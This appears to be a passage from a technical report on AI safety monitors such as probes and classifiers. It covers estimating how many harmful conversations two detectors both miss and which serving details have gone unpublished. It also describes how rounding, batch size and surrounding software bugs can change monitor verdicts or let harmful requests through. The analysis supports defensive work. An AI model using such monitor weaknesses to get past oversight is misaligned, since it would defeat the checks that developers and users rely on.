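If two detectors make independent errors, developers can use the overlap between them to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 harmful conversations that detector A flagged and 80 that detector B flagged, including 60 that both flagged. B caught 60% of A's cases, so if it caught 60% of all cases, there are about 133 in total. The two detectors found 120 between them, so they missed about 13. If they tend to miss the same kinds of attack, the true number is higher. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers'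 scores did with each other. A probe is therefore a good choice for the second detector, but the estimate would still probably be too low.

### Published details of the serving configuration

The accounts from Google DeepMind and Anthropic give little information about how the servers run the monitors.

| Detail | Gemini probes | Anthropic's production system |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size in service | No information | No information |
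| Number format | No information | No information |
| Batch-invariant kernels | No information | No information |
| Normalization of the probe's inputs | None in most of the published formulas; layer normalization in one design | None in the published formula |
| Basis for the threshold | Weighted errors on short validation prompts | 0.1% of WildChat flagged, in tests before deployment |
| Recalibration schedule | No information | No information |

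*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* gives a batch size of 32, but only for training, and omits details of the largest model for commercial reasons. Developers may have tested different batch sizes and reset thresholds regularly without publishing the results, so the missing details are not evidence of a fault. Developers also have reasons not to tell attackers too much about a security system.

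In the published formulas, each probe computes its score from one user's tokens and fixed weights, without batch statistics. Other requests could therefore affect the scores only through the model's activations, for example through rounding, a limit on tokens per expert or a shared quantization scale.

How much rounding could matter also depends on which text a monitor processes. The Gemini probes process only prompts, and batch size rarely changed a verdict on prompts in Khatri's tests. Anthropic's probe also processes the answer as the model generates it. In those tests, verdicts on answers changed much more often than verdicts on prompts in bfloat16, but never changed in 32-bit arithmetic. It would therefore be especially useful to know which number format Anthropic's system uses.

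During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that bugs in the software around the monitor could let harmful requests through as effectively as a jailbreak. They now consider end-to-end tests essential, because an implementation or configuration error can defeat even a perfect classifier.
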